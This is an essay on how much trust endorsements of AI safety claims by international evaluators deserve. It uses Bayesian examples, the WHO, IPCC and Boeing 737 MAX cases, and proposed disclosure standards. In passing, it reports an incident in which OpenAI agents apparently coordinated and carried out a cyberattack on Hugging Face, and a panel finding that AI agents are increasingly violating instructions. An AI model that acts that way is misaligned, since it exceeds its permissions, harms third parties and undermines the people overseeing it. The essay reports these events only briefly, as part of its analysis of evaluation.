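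The experiment would need a large sample. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 3 points between two groups takes about 1,100 people in each, or 7,700 per country. (This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.) With a sample of about 2,000 per country, like Lundgren and Tallberg's, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

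To find out whether criticism has more effect than approval, researchers would have to compare the rise in support after approval with the fall after criticism. With groups of equal size, detecting a 3-point difference between those changes takes three times as many people per group as detecting a single 3-point change. The larger study is worth the expense in at least one country because the 2015 experiment left this comparison unresolved.

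The choice of countries matters as much as the numbers. The United States and China have most of the developers, and their publics are the least enthusiastic about international regulation. Comparing India and Greece would show whether a UN verdict changes opinion more where people distrust their own government's ability to regulate AI. Kenya would represent countries that belong to the Network but have no frontier developer.

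A few additions would make the results more realistic. Some participants should read a government's attack on the UN body, since a real verdict would probably meet one. A follow-up two weeks later could show whether any change lasted. Participants could choose which of two AI systems to use for a small paid task, because people may say they trust a verdict without acting on it. Researchers could also replace the simple verdict with a graded one. Pfeuffer's *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* tested graded traffic-light labels on invented smart fridges and voice assistants.

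The evaluators' verdicts in the main experiment would be fictional, so researchers would have to tell participants this afterwards. They could also run a smaller version using only true statements. For example, both METR and the Panel reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages. Researchers could show all participants that finding, attribute it to METR for half and to the UN for the other half, and ask how likely it is to be true.

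## When does an endorsement deserve trust?

Experiments that measure how people react to an international body's endorsement cannot show whether the reaction is sensible. A sensible reader would first ask which body made the finding, and then how often that body endorses claims that turn out to be false.

### Who endorsed what?

The UN holds the copyright to the July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and hosts it on its website under the UN logo. But in a disclaimer near the front, the Panel states that the report "does not represent the views of the United Nations" and that mentioning a company's product does not imply UN endorsement. The findings therefore have the Panel's endorsement but not that of the UN's member states.

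Within a day, the United Nations (2026) had issued a press release that left out most of this. It described the members as independent of any government, company or institution, but omitted the sentence about whose views the report represents. It also quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, calling the realities in the report "independently verified". The Panel had reviewed other people's research and run no tests of its own, so "independently reviewed" would have been accurate.

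Journalists then shortened the story further. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* explains only in its last lines that the Panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory. The National reported that the Panel had "urged governments" to cooperate and invest in expertise, although the Panel is not allowed to recommend policies. Reuters wrote that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Straits Times kept that meaning in its headline, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The Jerusalem Post ran the same Reuters story online under an accurate headline, but the title shown in browsers is *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, and nobody on the Panel had mentioned a harm to science.

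"UN panel" is accurate and short enough for a headline, but readers may wrongly take it to mean that 193 governments agreed to the report. Guterres, the head of the UN, did show his support by urging leaders to use the report's evidence and act together.

The OECD has a harder version of this problem with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database built from news articles. The monitor's entry on the summer's break-in, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, opens with a notice that nobody should report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. Below the notice are a summary and a classification of the event as an "AI Incident", meaning one that caused actual harm. The OECD labels both as AI-generated.

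A 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how such verdicts are produced. Two OpenAI models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a third writes the summary from three articles. If the articles about an event suggest different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not check whether the articles are true, and it states that including an event is not an endorsement. If the OECD still uses the same models, OpenAI's models classified an incident involving OpenAI. The verdict looks correct in this case, but an official who wrote that "the OECD classifies this as an AI incident" would be attributing to the organisation a judgement that perhaps no one there made.

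Both disclaimers are honest and easy to find, but they fail because they apply to a whole document or website, and most readers see only one sentence from it. The OECD did better when it titled a paper based on the monitor's data *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, because anyone who cites the paper has to repeat the qualification.

### How much should one endorsement change your mind?

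Suppose 70% of developers' safety claims are true. An international body examines them and endorses 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones.

Out of 1,000 claims, 700 are true, and the body endorses 665 of them. It also endorses 90 of the 300 false ones. About 88% of the 755 claims it endorses are therefore true. A reader who knows nothing else about a claim should raise their confidence in it from 70% to about 88% on learning that the body endorsed it.

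The same method gives the other results in this table.

| What the reader learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the claim itself | 70% |
| One body endorses it | 88% |
| A second, equally good body independently endorses it | 96% |
| A second body merely repeats the first | 88% |
| A second body copies the first half the time and otherwise tests for itself | 92% |
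| One body endorses it, but that body endorses 60% of false claims | 79% |
| The first body examines the claim and declines to endorse it | 14% |

Two bodies judge a claim independently if, when the claim is false, a mistake by the first does not make a mistake by the second more likely. This condition is hard to meet. Even institutes in different countries fail it if they use the same flawed test or rely on the same data from the developer. The Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* share sources and a chair, so their agreement justifies less confidence than the 96% in the table.

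A reader can learn more from a refusal than from an endorsement. This body rarely rejects a true claim, so its refusal lowers the probability that the claim is true from 70% to 14%. But most bodies never examine most claims, so a reader can't learn anything from a body's silence unless it publishes a list of what it examined.

Nobody knows these rates for any AI evaluator, which is the calculation's weak point. Estimating them would require a record of past findings and how each turned out, and the Panel is too new to have one. Older institutions do have such records, and their failures show where false endorsements come from.

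### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the WHO tweeted a "fact check" stating that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and treated the opposite view as misinformation. It held that, except during certain medical procedures, the virus travelled in large droplets that soon fell to the ground. It therefore advised people to wash their hands and keep about a metre apart. Scientists now widely accept that people often catch the virus by inhaling particles that float in the air.

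Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the error to 1910. Charles Chapin, an American health official, was fighting the old belief that disease came from bad air, and argued that infection through the air was very unlikely. His view became standard and led later researchers to misread their evidence. For example, they saw that people mostly infect those close to them and took this as proof of droplet transmission, although floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them.

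The choice of experts made the error harder to notice. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, found that the WHO's advisory group consisted mostly of hospital doctors specialising in infectious disease. Scientists who study airborne particles, typically chemists and engineers, were not comparably represented. On 6 July 2020, 238 of them published an open letter with their evidence. Three days later, the WHO replied in a scientific brief that nobody had demonstrated airborne transmission.

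Many national authorities held the same position as the WHO, but their agreement was not independent confirmation. Greenhalgh and colleagues show that national briefings reproduced the WHO's reasoning, including its mistake about close contact. Japan's authorities, by contrast, accepted airborne spread early and acted on it.

The WHO corrected itself slowly. It promoted ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, and accepted in April 2021 that inhaling the particles mattered, still without using the word "airborne". In December 2021, it used the word on one page of its website, but it never drew attention to the change with a press conference or a major campaign. Jimenez and colleagues argue that the delay led people to spend time and money on disinfecting surfaces and installing plastic screens when they needed fresh air and better masks.

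The WHO's own chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, largely agreed with these critics, whose account one might otherwise discount a little because some of them had campaigned for the airborne view. On leaving the post in 2022, Swaminathan regretted not having said "much, much earlier" that the virus was airborne, according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*. In 2024, the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* set out agreed terms for germs that spread "through the air" and acknowledged that inconsistent use of words like "airborne" may have contributed to misleading information.

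It is unclear how much trust the WHO lost because of the error. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of 44,775 people in 40 countries. Confidence in the WHO was higher among people interviewed in 2020 (75.5%) than in 2017–2019 (59.1%), but the two groups differed in other ways, such as how many lived in cities. After adjusting for such differences, Guo and colleagues estimated that the pandemic reduced confidence more in countries with more cases. This estimate doesn't separate the effect of the error from that of the pandemic as a whole, and the interviews ended a year before the WHO's clearest correction.

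The American health agency, the CDC, made much the same mistake, and the figures for it cover a longer period. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* reports that the share of Americans with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 56% in 2022, and was still only 60% in 2024. Much of that fall was probably due to arguments about lockdowns, masks and vaccines rather than to this one scientific error.

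### The IPCC and the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was "very high", as quoted by Space Daily. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF that was not based on peer-reviewed research, according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010).

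The IPCC had rules that should have caught this, including a requirement that authors check the quality of every source. The IPCC (2010) admitted that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly. Reviewers had commented on the projection, but the authors and review editors did not adequately consider their comments, according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*.

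The case also complicates the suggestion that the AI Panel should adopt standard terms for confidence. Such terms help readers when evidence supports them. Here, "very high" made an unsupported date look carefully estimated.

The correction was much more thorough than the WHO's. In March 2010, two months after the IPCC admitted the error, its chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. According to the council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), 12 experts held public sessions and invited comments through an online questionnaire, and another 12 reviewed their draft. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, commissioned the work under a $950,000 contract, and several governments contributed. The reviewers were blunt about the IPCC's management and asked for more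 transparency and more consistent treatment of uncertainty, although a critic could fairly object to a parent body paying for the review. According to Scientific American, they also wanted IPCC authors to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed.

The AI Panel could follow that last recommendation immediately. Its account of the Mythos model relied partly on Anthropic's announcement, and it could mark such sources so that readers know which claims come from the company that sells the product.

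At least six reviews examined the IPCC within a year, and none found reason to doubt its main conclusions. The glacier sentence was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, and the IPCC's summary of the whole assessment did not contain the date. Even so, Harold Shapiro, who chaired the InterAcademy Council's committee, told reporters that the errors "did dent the credibility of the process".

The surveys cannot separate this dent from the effect of a scandal over climate scientists' stolen emails, which broke at almost the same time. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) reports that Americans' trust in scientists fell significantly between 2008 and 2010. But Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in a June 2010 survey, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing about the emails, and 71% of those could recall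 no details. The glacier error may have mattered most to people who were already following the argument.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its new control system, MCAS, could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In two later crashes, that sensor failed and the pilots could not regain control.

Regulators commonly leave checks to the manufacturer's employees, as the FAA did with Boeing, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and a regulator could never hire enough engineers to repeat all the work. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about the change only in fragments. An international team of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA's staff had been unable to assess the system properly as a whole. Boeing had also assumed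 that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds.

The FAA then had a chance to withdraw its endorsement. After the first crash, in October 2018, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

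The correction took 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf. The clearest sign of lost trust came from other regulators, which normally rely heavily on the FAA's certificates. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU's regulator then carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA. Passenger surveys are less helpful, since a person who refuses to board a 737 MAX may distrust Boeing, the FAA or both.

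An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's test results, and learns late or never about changes to the model, is in much the same position as the FAA in 2017. Approvals from 20 countries would not make the evaluation more trustworthy if all 20 relied on that evaluator.

### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

Institutions often correct themselves quietly because they expect an open admission to damage them. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested this fear in two experiments with 702 people. In the first, participants read an interview with a fictional psychologist about an old study. The psychologist either volunteered that the results were probably not quite right or insisted that the study had no weaknesses, and then either promised or refused to adopt better methods.

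Admitting the flaw made the psychologist seem more honest and well-meaning, but did not significantly change how people judged the psychologist's competence. The promise of reform mattered much more. The credibility of the psychologist's future research averaged about 4.2 on a six-point scale with the promise and 2.9 without it. The size of the promised reforms made no clear difference, so empty promises might also work, at least until someone checks whether the reforms were made.

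The participants were German speakers, many of them graduates, judging one imaginary researcher whose error had hurt nobody. The result may not apply to a UN body whose mistake had led to deaths. Still, it gives the AI Panel some reason to announce its corrections and say what it will do differently.

### What a finding should state

A reader can estimate how reliable an endorsement is only if the endorsing body discloses how it reached its judgement. The invented examples below show that this disclosure takes little extra space.

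| Item | Too vague to judge | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "The company's latest model" | The exact version, its tools, and whether the safeguards were on |
| Access | "With the developer's full cooperation" | "We read the model's raw reasoning. The developer refused access to its weights and supplied two of the five results." |
| Funding | "Independent" | "Two governments paid. The developer gave us free use of its model, worth $200,000." |
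| Uncertainty | "The risk is low" | "The model failed 60 independent attempts, so its true success rate could still be about 5%." |
| Dissent | "Broad consensus" | "34 of 40 members agreed. Four thought the risk was higher and two thought it was lower." |
| Expiry date | None | "Valid until 1 June 2027, or until the developer adds tools or retrains the model" |

Each of the three older cases would have looked different with one of these disclosures. If the FAA had recorded which version of MCAS its staff assessed, someone might have noticed that Boeing had since changed it. A note that the IPCC's date came from a campaign group's report would have made the date look weak. The WHO could have written that most of its advisers favoured the droplet explanation but that specialists in airborne particles disagreed.

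The expiry date will probably meet the most resistance, because developers would like to quote a favourable finding for as long as possible. A model can change the week after a test, and evaluators may find better ways to draw out the abilities of an unchanged model, so a date alone is not enough. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends that health authorities state what evidence would change their advice. An AI evaluator could similarly list the events that would make it test again.

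The evaluator should also put the main qualification in the sentence that people will quote. For example, a journalist can copy "Version 2 failed all our break-in tests, but we could not rule out a 5% success rate" without misreporting the result, although it is less exciting than "UN clears AI model".

### False reassurance or false alarm?

A body can always make fewer false endorsements by becoming stricter, but it will then turn down more true claims. Suppose the body in the earlier example tightens its standards so that it endorses only 10% of false claims and 70% of true ones. Out of the same 1,000 claims, it would endorse 30 false ones instead of 90, and refuse 210 true ones instead of 35.

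The stricter policy therefore prevents 60 false reassurances but adds 175 false alarms. It is worth adopting if a false reassurance does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true, by a wide margin, of a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. It may well not be true of a claim that a model translates tourist menus safely. A single standard would be too lax for the first claim or too strict for the second.

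False alarms are also easier to correct than missed dangers. A developer whose safe model fails a test has good reason to appeal and pay for a retest. If a dangerous model passes, the developer may not know the result is wrong and has little reason to check, so the first evidence of the mistake may be an accident.

But the calculation leaves out that people stop listening after frequent false alarms. Critics were still using one wrong date against the IPCC after reviewers had confirmed its main conclusions. Delaying a model also harms patients waiting for a drug it would have helped to find, though nobody will be able to identify them.

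Some warnings avoid both errors because they are almost impossible to get wrong. The Panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions would be true whether violations were common or extremely rare. A body could say the same about nearly any technology, so on its own the statement should hardly change a reader's estimate of how common violations are. The Panel's next clause, that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, is more useful because it could have been false.

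When the evidence is unclear, an institution can recommend an easy precaution without claiming to know the answer. In March 2020, the WHO could have said that airborne spread was unproven but possible, and that people should open windows in the meantime. Better masks were scarce, but fresh air was usually available. For a new AI model, the equivalent might be to limit access to a small group of vetted users for a few weeks while a second team repeats the tests.
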